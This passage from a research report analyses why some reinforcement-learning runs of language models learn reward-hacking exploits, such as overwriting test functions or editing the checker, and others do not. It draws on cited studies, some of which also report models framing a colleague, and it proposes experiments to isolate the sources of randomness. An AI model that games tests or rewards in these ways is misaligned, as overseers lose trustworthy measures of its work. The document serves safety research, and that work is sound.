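Part of the disagreement may come from the outcome measure. Two networks that are equally good overall can differ in accuracy on a fixed test set because they misclassify different images. Jordan estimates that most of the spread in his long runs arose this way. The standard deviation was 0.149 points on the 10,000 test images, but it would be 0.033 on an unlimited supply of similar images. FID summarises a whole set of images and reacts less to any single one.

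That can't be the full explanation, because different seeds did change the FID. The image generators with identical seeds must have stayed more alike in behaviour than those with different seeds, so rounding errors did not grow as far as they could have. How far they grow depends on the model, the learning rate, the length of training and probably much else. Results from same-seed repeats differed just as much between *LODESTAR*, where they had almost no spread, and *Beyond Model Capacity*, where the spread was large. The same-seed spread measured for one training recipe is therefore a poor guide to the spread for another.

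### Steady scores, changing behaviour

Average scores in recent language-model reinforcement learning often differ little between seeds. The four studies compared under prompt order all had standard deviations or ranges below two percentage points. Yu and colleagues also used three seeds to repeat their own method, which adds a reward for useful tool calls.

| Reward | Three seeds, tasks like those in training | Three seeds, less familiar tasks |
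|---|---|---|
| outcome only | 48.0%, 46.8%, 48.8% | 44%, 42%, 43% |
| outcome and tool calls | 69.2%, 68.0%, 68.8% | 48%, 47%, 49% |

A gap of 20 points is clearly more than seed noise here. However, three runs give only a rough estimate of that noise, and a standard deviation of 1.0 point is compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.5 to 6.3 points.

Measurements of behaviour can vary more between runs. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B to reason about a group conversation and then decide whether to speak or stay silent. One reward was given for correct decisions, and another added a bonus when the decision depended on the model's reasoning. Results differed more among three runs with the first reward than between the two rewards. How much the content of the reasoning affected the decision also varied from run to run. With only one run per reward, a researcher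 could easily have mistaken this variation for an effect of the bonus.

Their main comparison also shows how a summary score can hide a change in behavior. The models trained with the two rewards had macro-F1 scores (which weight speaking and silence equally) of 0.520 and 0.549. But the first model spoke at 33% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, and the second at 25%.

Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, give an example closer to reward hacking. They trained models on competitive programming with rewards that ranged from lenient to strict. The lenient rewards used only small tests, so a brute-force program could earn full reward even if it was far too slow for the real task. On hard problems, lenient rewards led to more programs that ran out of time or memory, while strict rewards led to more wrong answers. The share of problems solved under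 the full tests stayed nearly the same.

Zheng and colleagues then blended the weights of a lenient and a strict model in different proportions, including some that extrapolated past either original model. The share of hard problems solved stayed almost flat over a wide range of blends, but 47% of the hard problems were solved by some blends and not by others. The reward caused these differences, but two runs that differ by chance could also have equal scores and different rates of exploitation.

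If the score counts rewarded answers, a model with 60% honest solutions scores the same as one with 40% honest solutions and 20% exploits. A test that counts only honest solutions would reveal that difference, but a rare exploit can go unnoticed in both scores. An exploit in 0.1% of answers changes the score by at most 0.1 points, well within the usual spread between seeds. Further training would still sample it every few steps, often enough to reinforce it.

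Scores also vary little between runs because each one averages over many answers. Jordan's classifiers disagreed on about 5% of images, but their accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 points because their individual errors largely cancelled out. Whether a run learns a particular exploit is a single event, so no averaging reduces the variation. If each run has a 50% chance of learning the exploit, about half the runs will learn it, however similar their average scores are.

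Runs that agree on familiar problems may differ on unfamiliar ones. Jordan trained 1,000 classifiers on ImageNet, a large set of photographs. After he removed the noise caused by the test sets' limited size, the classifiers' accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.034 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on sketches. Similarly, a benchmark that gives models no opportunity to cheat could fail to show that runs differ in how much they cheat.

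If the honest solve rate is 60% and an exploit earns full reward on every problem, a run that learns the exploit will climb towards 100% reward and stand out from the others. Similar rewards across runs therefore make it unlikely that such an exploit has taken over in only some of them, but they don't rule out an exploit that is rare or partial.

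## Which sources plausibly decide whether an exploit is found

A source of randomness decides whether an exploit takes over if redrawing only that source changes the outcome. Many redraws change the course of a run but not its result. For example, a rounding error can change one token and then every later rollout, but it doesn't decide the outcome if the run learns the exploit either way.

A source's total share measures how often it decides a yes-or-no outcome. It is the chance that redrawing only that source flips the outcome, divided by the chance that two independent runs disagree. If changing only the prompt order flips the outcome 10% of the time, and two independent runs disagree 40% of the time, prompt order has a total share of 25%.

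No published study seems to have varied one source alone and counted how many runs found an exploit. Deng and colleagues came closest by repeating runs with a fixed prompt order, but they measured when exploitation began, and several other sources still varied. The evidence for or against each source therefore comes from arithmetic and from experiments that changed several sources at once.

### Three regimes

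Let m be the number of rewarded exploits that a run would sample on average if the model never changed:

m = exposure × number of rollouts in the run

The chance that a run samples no rewarded exploit is then about e^(−m).

| m | Chance that a run finds none | Chance that one of two runs finds it and the other doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 17% |
| 0.7 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 37% | 47% |
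| 3 | 5% | 9% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.01% |

When m is far below one, almost no run finds the exploit, and redrawing a source of randomness rarely changes that. When m is near one, whether a run finds the exploit depends on luck in sampling. When m is far above one, nearly every run finds the exploit, and chance mainly affects when the exploit takes over.

Finding an exploit once may not be enough for it to take over. If a run needs at least ten rewarded exploits, the middle regime moves up to expected counts between about 5 and 16, where the chance of getting ten rises from 5% to 95%. If it needs a hundred, the regime runs from about 84 to 117. As the required number grows, the regime becomes proportionally narrower, so luck in the count can decide the outcome for a smaller range of recipes.

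Because exposure changes during training, m describes only the starting point.

Prime Intellect's planted words were all in the high regime. Even "Tuesday", the rarest, had an m of about 20 at its measured rate.

### Overwriting the tests

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, measured the 0.09% starting rate for Qwen3-4B's run_tests() exploit. At that rate, 200 steps of 256 rollouts give an m of about 46, so their runs test the high regime directly. The true m is lower because the 0.09% includes failed attempts, but even a quarter of 46 would leave only a 1 in 100,000 chance of never finding the exploit.

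Every run without a safeguard learned the exploit, as expected from the arithmetic. Exploits outnumbered correct answers after about 80 to 100 steps. At the starting rate, the first attempt would appear around step 4, so most of those steps passed while the exploit was spreading.

In the ten-seed follow-up, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, all ten runs on hard problems learned the exploit, but only six of ten did so on easier ones. (Ten out of ten is still compatible with a true rate as low as 74%, and six out of ten with anything from 26% to 88%.)

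Chance failure to find the exploit probably doesn't explain why four runs never learned to use it. For 40% of runs to find nothing in 400 steps, m would have to be about 0.9, which means one rewarded exploit per 110,000 rollouts. That is about a hundredth of the 0.09% rate measured on the hard problems. The starting rate could be lower on the easy problems, but a hundredfold drop seems unlikely with the same model and loophole.

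The effect of longer training supports the same conclusion. If the four honest runs had not found the exploit yet, doubling their length should have let two or three of them find it. But when Wong and colleagues extended the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps, they saw only minor differences in exploitation, though a low learning rate late in training could also have kept a late discovery from spreading.

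A more likely explanation is that all ten runs found the exploit, but it failed to spread in four of them. Honest solutions also earn reward, and on easy problems they are common enough to compete with the exploit. When the two are reinforced almost equally, a few early rollouts can determine which one spreads even though m is large, so chance can decide the outcome in the high regime too.

Imperfect safeguards produced a similar split. *Steering RL Training* tried each safeguard with three seeds. In two setups one run learned the exploit, and in another two runs did. In most runs, the exploit ended up either absent or in 40% to 60% of answers. Of 24 runs with an imperfect safeguard, five ended with exploits in more than 20% of answers.

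A safeguard that withheld reward from 90% of exploits would reduce m from 46 to 4.6, and only 1% of runs would then never be rewarded for an exploit. So most of the runs that stayed honest had probably been rewarded for some exploits. Three seeds per setup are too few to estimate how often each outcome occurs, but a tipping point would produce all-or-nothing results like these within a single setup.

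### Models, environments and contaminated data

In experiments at the UK AI Security Institute, the seed seems to have mattered much less than the model. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained two Olmo models and two GPT-OSS models on competitive programming with three known exploits. They first fine-tuned each model on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the exploits, then ran reinforcement learning with two seeds per model.

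| Setting | Olmo 7B | Olmo 32B | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents only | both runs exploit | both exploit | neither exploits | neither exploits |
| Documents and hints in the prompt | both exploit | both exploit | both exploit | both exploit |

If chance alone had determined which four of the eight runs in the first row exploited, they would have been exactly the four runs of one family only about 3% of the time. But two seeds per model are too few to rule out a moderate effect of chance, since a model that exploits in 80% of its runs would exploit in both 64% of the time.

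The Olmo models also came from before the developers' post-training and received only a short round of instruction tuning, whereas the GPT-OSS models were the finished public versions. Before reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned models very rarely used the exploits without hints. To get any exploitation in this setting, Golechha and colleagues had to use larger groups of rollouts, which gave a rare exploit more chances to appear, and a looser clipping limit, which let updates increase its probability more.

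Seeds still affected what else the models learned. Both Olmo 7B runs in the first row learned to exploit, but in one test, one run framed a colleague 65% of the time and the other 39%. One Olmo 32B run in another experiment learned to exploit and later lost the behaviour, so whether an exploit has "taken over" can depend on when training stops.

GPT-OSS can learn exploits in other settings. Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 on a more varied set of coding environments. Both models found their first exploits fairly easily without documents about them, helped by a curriculum designed to encourage exploration. Kimi never found one in the SWE-Fixer environment, although Yudelson and Ivanov also had trouble finding good settings for it. Whether a model finds an exploit therefore depends on both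 the model and the environment.

Low exposure may also explain why EleutherAI's Qwen3 models hardly learned to exploit unless the prompt asked for it, and why Wang and colleagues saw no exploitation in two settings. None of these studies measured exposure precisely enough to calculate m, so the exploit could have been too rare to find or too slow to spread. Counting the rewarded exploits in the training logs would show which happened. A count of zero would mean the run never found the exploit, while dozens would mean it found the exploit but didn't learn to use it more often.

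*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small change in the data can change whether a model learns to exploit its task. The task is an arithmetic puzzle in which the model returns both its solution and the file that tests it, so it can change the test or the puzzle itself. With reinforcement learning alone, only two of eight models learned to exploit this.

Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 15,599 answers from a stronger model, of which about 1.2%, or roughly 190, happened to be exploits. Qwen2.5-7B then learned to exploit within 100 steps of reinforcement learning and eventually did so in 96% of its answers. When they removed the exploits from the fine-tuning data, the same model's exploit rate stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning.

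If the fine-tuned model used exploits as often as its examples did, each step of 256 rollouts would have contained about three exploits, and the whole run nearly 2,000, which is far into the high regime. But the contamination didn't always cause exploits to take over. Llama-3.1-8B's exploit rate stayed near zero after the same fine-tuning, and the rates of two smaller models stayed below 20%.

Khalifa and colleagues do not report repeating any run with a different seed, so chance could explain any one of these contrasts. A second experiment makes it less likely that chance explains all of them. They fixed the fine-tuning set at 2,000 examples and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them exploits. In all three models, exploitation rose most slowly with 5% exploits.

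Other comparisons between recipes rest on single runs and are harder to trust. When Wong and colleagues used a prompt that explained the tests in more detail, the model exploited 21% of the time, compared with 79% in the main setup. When Prime Intellect told models that they could optimise for any scoring pattern, the planted word took over earlier than usual in a 1-billion-parameter model but didn't take over within 100 steps in a 3-billion-parameter one. Either difference could be real or due to chance.

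### Can early luck explain the spread in onset?

Sampling luck should average out when hundreds of rewarded exploits precede onset, as they did in Lyu and colleagues' runs. Yet in Deng and colleagues' data, onset varied by roughly 45% on average between runs of the same recipe. Luck in sampling the early exploits could still explain this variation if each exploit makes the next more likely.

Suppose a run starts with 0.23 rewarded exploits per step on average, and each one adds 0.07 to that rate for the rest of the run. After n rewarded exploits, the average wait for the next is

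1 / (0.23 + 0.07n) steps

The first rewarded exploit takes 4.3 steps on average. After ten, the average wait for the next one is about one step, and after a hundred it is a seventh of a step. Each wait is random, with a standard deviation equal to its average, so the long early waits contribute most of the variation. It takes about 1,800 rewarded exploits for the exploit to appear in half of 256 rollouts, but the waits for the first ten account for 78% of the variance in onset. An estimate of the role of luck based on all 1,800 would therefore be much too low.

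Even so, the total effect is modest unless the exploit is rare at the start.

| Rewarded exploits per step at the start | Average onset | Standard deviation | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | step 58 | 2.5 steps | 4% |
| 0.23 | step 93 | 8.5 steps | 9% |
| 0.023 | step 153 | 46 steps | 30% |
| 0.0023 | step 550 | 435 steps | 79% |

The second row fits Wong and colleagues' range of 80 to 100 steps, partly because the value of 0.07 was chosen to give an onset in that range. A spread of 9% is still too small for Deng and colleagues' runs, which used the same model and a nearly identical environment.

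Uneven effects could make up the difference. In the fitted simulator, exploits on some problems spread to other problems much more than the rest. If only one exploit in ten had any effect, and that effect were ten times as large, the average onset would be around step 120 with a standard deviation of 46 steps, or 38% of the average. That is close to the observed spread, but nobody has measured how uneven the effects are in real runs.

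The explanation also depends on how a rare exploit's probability grows. In the toy model, the first few doublings need only a handful of rewarded exploits. If growth is instead proportional to the square of the probability, as Lyu and colleagues' onsets suggest, every doubling needs about the same number of rewarded exploits. With hundreds of them before onset, luck would then mostly average out, leaving a spread of only several percent.

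Some of the spread may have nothing to do with early luck. A run in which exploits level off at 45% of rollouts counts as never reaching onset, even though it hardly differs from one that levels off at 55%. The growth rate could also vary between runs, and a 20% slower rate makes onset about 25% later. Compounding plausibly explains part of the spread, but the existing data don't show how much.

### Judging the five sources

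Rollout sampling is the most likely source to decide whether a run finds an exploit. When m is near one, the arithmetic leaves little doubt about this. In some recipes, the simulator also produced a realistic spread of onsets with sampling as its only source of randomness.

But in the clearest split outcomes, on easy problems and under imperfect safeguards, all the runs had probably sampled rewarded exploits. The seed in the follow-up to *Steering RL Training* also controlled the prompt order and the general random number generators, so those splits can't be attributed to sampling alone. Confidence is high that sampling decides whether an exploit is found in the middle regime, and moderate that it causes most of the disagreements between real runs.

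Prompt order probably affects when an exploit appears more often than whether it appears. If a run makes a whole number of passes through its prompts, m is the same for every order, because each prompt gets the same number of rollouts. The follow-up's runs made about six and a half passes, so an unlucky shuffle could delay a susceptible problem but not exclude it.

Prompt order could still decide the outcome near a tipping point, by determining how well the model solves problems honestly when it first finds the exploit. Deng and colleagues' curricula roughly doubled the time to onset, though they were far more extreme than a typical shuffle. In a run shorter than one pass, the shuffle also determines which prompts the model sees. If a run uses a fifth of its prompts and only three can produce the exploit, there is a 51% chance that the model sees none of the three. Order rarely decides the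 outcome in runs with several passes (moderate confidence), but it can in shorter ones (high confidence).

New LoRA weights seem unlikely to often decide whether an exploit is found. They leave the starting model unchanged, so they don't affect m, and their random effect on how an update spreads largely averages out over hundreds of matrices. The best evidence against this view is older experiments in which starting weights caused large differences between game-playing networks and between fine-tuned classifiers. Those networks had new weights that directly affected the output, which LoRA avoids. Confidence is moderate for LoRA and low for PPO's value head, whose effect on exploits nobody seems to have tested.

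If each run trains its own reward model, that model's random starting weights can move m from zero to well above one. I am fairly confident that these weights can decide whether a run finds an exploit.

GPU arithmetic probably has little effect on how many runs learn an exploit, but it can change which ones do. Suppose 60% of a recipe's runs learn an exploit, mostly because of sampling luck. If rounding made the rollouts of two runs with the same seed diverge early enough, only one of the two would learn the exploit up to 48% of the time. Reusing a seed that avoided the exploit once therefore does little to ensure that a repeat run on ordinary hardware will avoid it too.

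The mismatch between generation and training software could slow or stop an exploit, but it comes mainly from the choice of software, so it would push every run of a recipe in the same direction. Random rounding very likely makes runs diverge, but it probably doesn't favour finding an exploit over missing it.

Random arrival times in asynchronous training probably work much like rounding errors. Golechha and colleagues trained asynchronously, with rollouts one step behind, and the two seeds agreed in all eight pairs in the table. This is weak evidence that timing doesn't affect the outcome, because the results were so clear-cut that small timing differences had little chance of changing them.

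Timing has a more direct effect when a system discards late rollouts. If it discards 9% of them and exploits take as long as other rollouts, m falls by 9%. At an m of 1, this raises the chance of finding nothing from 37% to 40%. Slow exploits would be discarded more often, but this would happen in every run of the recipe, so it would not by itself explain why runs differ. Without a direct test, confidence is only low to moderate that arrival times rarely decide whether a run finds an exploit.

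## Experiments that isolate one source

To find out why one run learns an exploit and another doesn't, a researcher has to vary one source of randomness and hold the others fixed. Ordinary training software makes this difficult because several sources share a seed and some have none. A good experiment therefore starts by giving each source its own seed where possible, then measuring how much runs still differ when every seed is fixed.

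### A random stream for each source

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) repeated its training with three sets of seeds. Each set changed the data shuffle, the initial LoRA weights and rollout sampling at once, so the repeats can't test the paper's suggestion that sampling may add to the variation between GRPO runs.

Nagarajan and colleagues avoided the problem in their Breakout experiments with separate generators. For a language model, one generator for all rollouts isn't enough, because a longer first rollout would shift the random numbers of all the others. The remedy is to compute a separate seed for each rollout:

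rollout seed = hash(sampling seed, step, prompt, rollout number)

A hash function always turns the same inputs into the same number, and different inputs into numbers that look unrelated. If each rollout's seed is a hash of its step, prompt and rollout numbers, rollout 5 for prompt 310 at step 12 gets the same random numbers regardless of how long the other rollouts are or which GPU generates it.

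If rollouts' random numbers depend on the step number, an experiment that changes the prompt order also changes the sampling. For example, when a new shuffle moves prompt 310 from step 12 to step 40, its rollouts get new random numbers. Using the number of the current pass through the data instead prevents this.

Built-in seeding also needs checking. According to Hu and colleagues, verl's deterministic mode resets the generator for every request, using the base seed plus the number of the server copy. If this description is exact, all rollouts that one copy generates for a prompt get the same random numbers. Batch-invariant kernels would then make those rollouts identical, so the group would produce no update. If a group contains duplicates, the seed must also include the rollout number.

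Shared random numbers keep two runs alike only while their weights are almost equal. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) nudged a model's weights in opposite directions and compared the rewards of the two versions on grade-school mathematics. Sharing sampling seeds made the difference in reward less noisy with the smallest nudge (a variance ratio of 0.82, where 1 means no benefit) but did not help with larger ones. Holding the sampling stream fixed is still well defined, because both runs use the same random numbers even after their rollouts differ.

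### The same-seed control

The first check is to run the same training recipe twice on deterministic software with every random number stream fixed. The weights should match bit for bit, and any difference means that a source of randomness is still uncontrolled. Nagarajan and colleagues compared the weights at intervals throughout training.

Both runs need the same kind of hardware and the same software versions. Nagarajan and colleagues' deterministic program produced different learning curves on two machines. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a result that seemed to depend on the seed but had changed because of a library update.

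The researcher then returns to ordinary software and repeats the runs with the same seeds. Any differences between runs that share seeds now come from what the seeds don't control. Running twenty sets of seeds twice each is more informative than repeating one set many times, because nearly every run with that one set might learn the exploit.

Suppose 60% of runs learn the exploit. Two runs with different seeds then disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). If 5 of the 20 same-seed pairs (25%) disagree, the total share of unseeded randomness is about 52% (25/48). This estimate is rough, since 5 out of 20 is compatible with a true disagreement rate from 9% to 49%.

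If pairs of runs with the same seed disagree almost as often as unrelated runs, later comparisons on the same software will fail, because disagreement is already near its maximum and changing the prompt order can't visibly increase it. The remaining experiments then need deterministic software.

### Varying one source

The simplest design fixes every source except one and measures how much the outcome still varies. Averaging this variation over many settings of the fixed sources gives the total share for the source left free.

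Testing one source under too few settings of the others can produce conflicting results. Earlier studies disagreed about whether language models are sensitive to the order of the examples in a prompt. In *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024) attribute the disagreement to interactions, because the effect of order depended on how the researchers had chosen the examples. In their fine-tuning experiments, they combined 10 draws of the source under study with 100 settings of the others, and they advise using at least as many settings as draws.

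They also calculate an importance score:

importance = (spread from the source − spread from all the others) / total spread

A source counts as important in this analysis if its score is above zero. This standard is demanding because a source can change many outcomes and still score below zero if the other sources together change more.

Most researchers can't afford a thousand reinforcement learning runs. The cheapest version of the experiment uses many settings and runs each one twice, changing only one source of randomness between the two runs. For a yes-or-no outcome, the researcher only has to count how many pairs have different outcomes.

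### Sharing one source

The opposite design keeps one source the same across two runs and redraws everything else, as Bjorck and colleagues did with starting weights and first experience. The correlation between the paired outcomes estimates that source's first-order share of the variance, which excludes effects that depend on the other sources.

It also needs many runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a first-order share of 20%, a researcher needs about 150 pairs, or 300 runs (with a one-sided test at the 5% level). Using more runs per draw reduces the total. Ten prompt orders with ten runs each would give roughly the same chance with 100 runs.

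One set of runs can serve both designs:

| Run | Starting weights | Prompt order | Rollout sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | draw A | draw A | draw A |
| 2 | draw B | draw B | draw B |
| 3 | draw A | draw B | draw A |

Runs 1 and 3 differ only in prompt order, so pairs like this estimate prompt order's total share of the variance. Runs 2 and 3 have only prompt order in common, so pairs like this estimate its first-order share. With 25 ordinary runs arranged in a circle, 25 extra runs give 25 pairs of each kind. Each extra run repeats one ordinary run but uses the prompt order of the next run in the circle.

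### Crossing several sources

A factorial design takes several draws from each source of randomness and runs every combination. It can directly measure interactions between sources, such as whether a prompt order that delays the exploit with one set of starting weights also delays it with another.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) used a small factorial design on simple simulated tasks. A language model wrote five reward functions, and the researchers trained an agent with each of them using the same five seeds, for 25 runs per task. They estimated the variance due to the reward functions as

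(mean square between functions − residual mean square) / 5

The mean square between functions is five times the variance of their average scores. Even if the functions were equally good, luck in individual runs would make these averages differ, and the subtraction removes this effect. On the DoorKey-8×8 task, the choice of function accounted for 96% of the variance, with an interval from 66% to 100%.

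That study had only one run per combination, so it couldn't separate interactions from randomness that no seed controls. Repeating each combination with identical seeds solves this, because the repeats differ only through unseeded randomness. But five draws each of starting weights, prompt order and sampling make 125 combinations, so running each one twice takes 250 runs. Using only two or three draws requires fewer runs but gives a poor estimate of how much variation each source causes.

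### Branching from a checkpoint

Branching can show when the outcome of training becomes fixed. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues described the method in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019). They trained an image classifier for k steps, made two copies, and finished training the copies with different data orders and different random alterations of the images. They then blended the two sets of final weights in varying proportions. If the error rose by less than two percentage points at every blend, they considered the network stable from step k.

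Only the smallest network was stable from the start. ResNet-20 became stable after 3% of training, and the larger ResNet-50 after 20%. Copies made later have less time to drift apart, which could also make them look stable. Frankle and colleagues therefore repeated the test on two networks, training the copies for the full length after the split and restarting the learning-rate schedule. The results were indistinguishable from the original ones.

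For exploits, a researcher can count how many runs learn the exploit. Suppose half of all runs do. The researcher saves four runs at step 40 and starts 20 copies of each with new random streams. The exploit is learned by 95% of the first run's copies, 90% of the second's, 10% of the third's and 5% of the fourth's. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome with proportion q is q(1 − q), which averages 0.069 over the four groups. At the start of training, when q was one half, the variance was 0.25, so about 28% of it comes from randomness after step 40.

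Each copy needs the weights, the optimiser's running averages and the position in the prompt list. In asynchronous training, it also needs the rollouts waiting in the buffer. Frankle and colleagues' concern about time matters more here, because a copy that starts at step 150 of 200 has only 50 steps left to find the exploit. Restarting the learning-rate schedule gives it more time, but the higher learning rate could itself help the exploit spread.

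If every random stream is changed in the copies, branching shows when the outcome was settled but not what settled it. Changing only the prompt order or only the sampling after the split would show which sources can still affect the outcome at that point. No published study seems to have used branching to find when an exploit becomes inevitable in a language model's training.

### Replaying logged rollouts

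Some experiments control which rollouts the trainer receives. To test the effect of GPU arithmetic, a researcher can save the rollouts and rewards from one run and feed them, in the same order, to a trainer that rounds differently. Any difference in the final weights then comes from the arithmetic. The experiment takes little compute because the model doesn't generate new rollouts.

In a replay, the rollouts stay the same even when the weights change, so small differences in the weights can't grow by changing the rollouts. Replay therefore shows how much rounding changes an update, but not whether rounding changes what the run learns.

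Replay can also underestimate the mismatch between the generating and training software. When both programs only score saved text, their rounding errors cancel more than in live training, where the errors also affect which tokens the model picks. Zhu, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Different Parallelism, Same Bits*, measured this difference on Qwen3-30B-A3B. Over long responses, the total mismatch was typically 3.0 times as large in live training as in a replay. As the run began to collapse, it was 12.5 times as large.

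The log should include the token probabilities from the original run, because rescoring the text doesn't recover them exactly. When *ScaleRLT* (2026) rescored rollouts with the same 32-bit weights, about 1% of log-probabilities differed by more than 0.00001 in 96-token rollouts and about 18% in 4,096-token rollouts. With BF16 weights, 89% to 98% differed by more than that amount.

A live comparison tests how a source of randomness affects a whole training run. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* trained the same 30-billion-parameter model with vLLM and with a generator that exactly matches the trainer. With vLLM, the training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280, while the matched run reached 0.753. Live runs also diverge by chance, so a live comparison needs many more repeats than a replay.

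### Removing and inserting exploits

A more direct test of early luck is to remove the first rewarded exploits from the updates and see whether the run still learns to exploit. *Steering RL Training* tried permanent removal, which it calls screening. Even with a perfect detector, the final exploit rate rose to 0.9%. Correct solutions that also overwrote the tests stayed in the training data and probably sustained the behaviour. An experiment on early luck would have to remove these solutions too.

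How the trainer removes an exploit also matters. Suppose a group of eight contains one rewarded exploit and seven failures. If the trainer drops the exploit before computing the advantages, the seven remaining rewards are equal and the group produces no update. If it only sets the exploit's advantage to zero afterwards, each failure keeps an advantage of −0.35 and the update still pushes its probability down. Dropping the exploit first is cleaner, but it shrinks the batch, so a control arm should drop honest successes from similar groups.

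Removing a single rewarded instance of the exploit would probably do little, because at 0.23 instances per step another soon occurs. Removing the first ten would delay learning of the exploit by about 43 steps, if the rate doesn't rise. If just as many runs still learn the exploit, the early instances affect only when they learn it. If fewer do, the early instances also affect whether a run learns it, perhaps because the delay gave the model time to learn honest solutions.

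In an insertion experiment, the researcher takes a run that hasn't found the exploit and replaces one of its rollouts with a rewarded exploit for the same prompt. It is better to sample the exploit from the current checkpoint than to copy it from another run, because a copied exploit may be text that this model would almost never write. At a propensity of 0.09%, sampling one takes about 1,100 attempts. In the control arm, the researcher replaces the same rollout with an honest success.

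Inserting a few exploits into a run can distinguish a run that never found the exploit from one in which it failed to spread. If the exploit then takes over, the run had missed it only through bad luck in sampling. Lyu and colleagues' planted patterns and the contaminated data in *Countdown-Code* test this less precisely, because fine-tuning on them changed the starting model.

### Replaying the order of arrival

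In asynchronous training, a researcher can make timing repeatable by recording it. The log needs to contain

- the rollouts in each batch and their order
- the version of the weights that wrote each token
- the rollouts that the system discarded.

In the second run, the trainer waits for the rollouts listed in the log, and the generators load new weights at the recorded tokens. The model still generates its own rollouts, so its updates still affect the data it later trains on. With fixed seeds and deterministic arithmetic, the second run should match the first exactly. It loses some of the speed of asynchronous training because the trainer has to wait.

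To vary only the timing, a researcher could make one run process rollouts in the arrival order logged from another. This works for the first few batches, but then the rollouts change length, and the logged order may put the slowest rollout first. The controller can avoid this by simulating the delays, calculating each rollout's arrival time from its length plus a random delay drawn from a separate random number stream.

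In agent training, the researcher would also have to log the tools' results. These logs help only as long as the model makes the same tool calls as in the first run.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose 20% of runs learn an exploit under one condition and 60% under another. The standard formula for comparing two proportions is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

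Here n is the number of runs per arm, p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and p̄ is their average. The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With rates of 0.2 and 0.6, the formula gives (1.36 + 0.53)² / 0.16 = 22.3, so each arm needs 23 runs.

Fisher's exact test, a more cautious choice for small samples, needs about 28 runs per arm. A study that tests five sources separately should also use a stricter threshold for each, and at the 1% level the formula gives 34 runs per arm. With the usual three seeds per arm, no result can be significant, because the p-value is 0.1 even if all three runs exploit in one arm and none do in the other.

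Verma applies a similar calculation to average scores:

n = 2σ² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ²

Δ is the difference to detect and σ is the standard deviation between runs, which Verma measured at about 5 percentage points.

| Difference to detect | Runs per arm |
|---|---|
| exploit rate of 20% or 60% | 23 |
| exploit rate of 40% or 60% | 97 |
| exploit rate of 50% or 60% | 388 |
| average score, gain of 5 points | 16 |
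| average score, gain of 3 points | 44 |
| average score, gain of 2 points | about 99 |

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs in both cases. Verma concludes that most small gains reported in reinforcement learning would fail this test, but that conclusion depends heavily on σ. Several of the language-model studies described earlier found a σ of about one point. At that value, the formula gives only four runs per arm for a gain of two points, or six after a correction for small samples.

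Verma also warns against using the variation between checkpoints of one run or the error from a small test set in the formula, because neither measures how much separate runs differ.

Researchers can reduce σ for average scores with steadier training or better tests. In one of Verma's comparisons, a 4-bit version of the model varied a third as much between runs, so the comparison needed about 7 runs instead of 56. Researchers can't reduce σ this way when the outcome is yes or no. If 40% of runs learn the exploit, the standard deviation is 49 percentage points, however carefully the researcher tests each model.

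### Onset times and runs without one

Comparing onset times can reveal a difference between arms even when every run eventually learns the exploit. If onset time typically varies by 45% within a recipe, as in Deng and colleagues' data, seven or eight runs per arm are enough to detect a doubling in onset time.

When the arms differ mainly in how many runs learn the exploit, onset times add little statistical power. If 20% of runs learn it in one arm and 60% in the other, a test that uses onset times needs about 20 runs per arm, compared with 23 for a test that ignores them. This assumes that the exploit's chance of taking over at each step is higher in one arm by a constant factor.

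The mean onset step is unreliable when some runs never reach onset. Suppose six of ten runs reach onset at steps 60, 70, 80, 90, 100 and 120, and four haven't reached it when training ends at step 200. Counting those four as 200, as Deng and colleagues would, gives a mean of 132. If training had lasted 400 steps and the four still hadn't reached onset, the mean would be 212, even though the other six onsets were the same. Leaving the four out gives 87, which makes the recipe look more prone to exploits than it is. The median of all ten runs is 110 for either training length, but it only works if more than half the runs reach onset.

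Survival analysis, which medical researchers use for patients who outlive a study, records these runs as "later than step 200". The Kaplan–Meier estimate multiplies together, for each onset, the fraction of the remaining runs that didn't exploit at that step. It is most useful when a run stops early. Suppose one of the four honest runs collapses at step 85. The first three onsets leave 70% of runs without one. After the collapse only six runs remain, so the next three onsets reduce this to

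70% × 5/6 × 4/5 × 3/4 = 35%

The estimated share of runs that exploit by step 200 is therefore 65%, not 60%. This assumes that the collapsed run would otherwise have behaved like the remaining ones, which may be wrong if the collapse and the exploit have a common cause. The log-rank test compares two arms by checking, at each onset, whether one arm has more of the onsets than expected from its share of the remaining runs.

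### What a study would cost

The open environment from *Steering RL Training* is small enough for such a study. A 200-step run with Qwen3-4B took about three hours on four H200 GPUs. Slightly longer runs on five GPUs cost about $60 each, at $3.40 per GPU-hour.

The easier problems from the follow-up are the better choice because only some runs learned the exploit on them. At the same speed, each 400-step run would take 24 GPU-hours and cost about $82.

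| Part of the study | Runs | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
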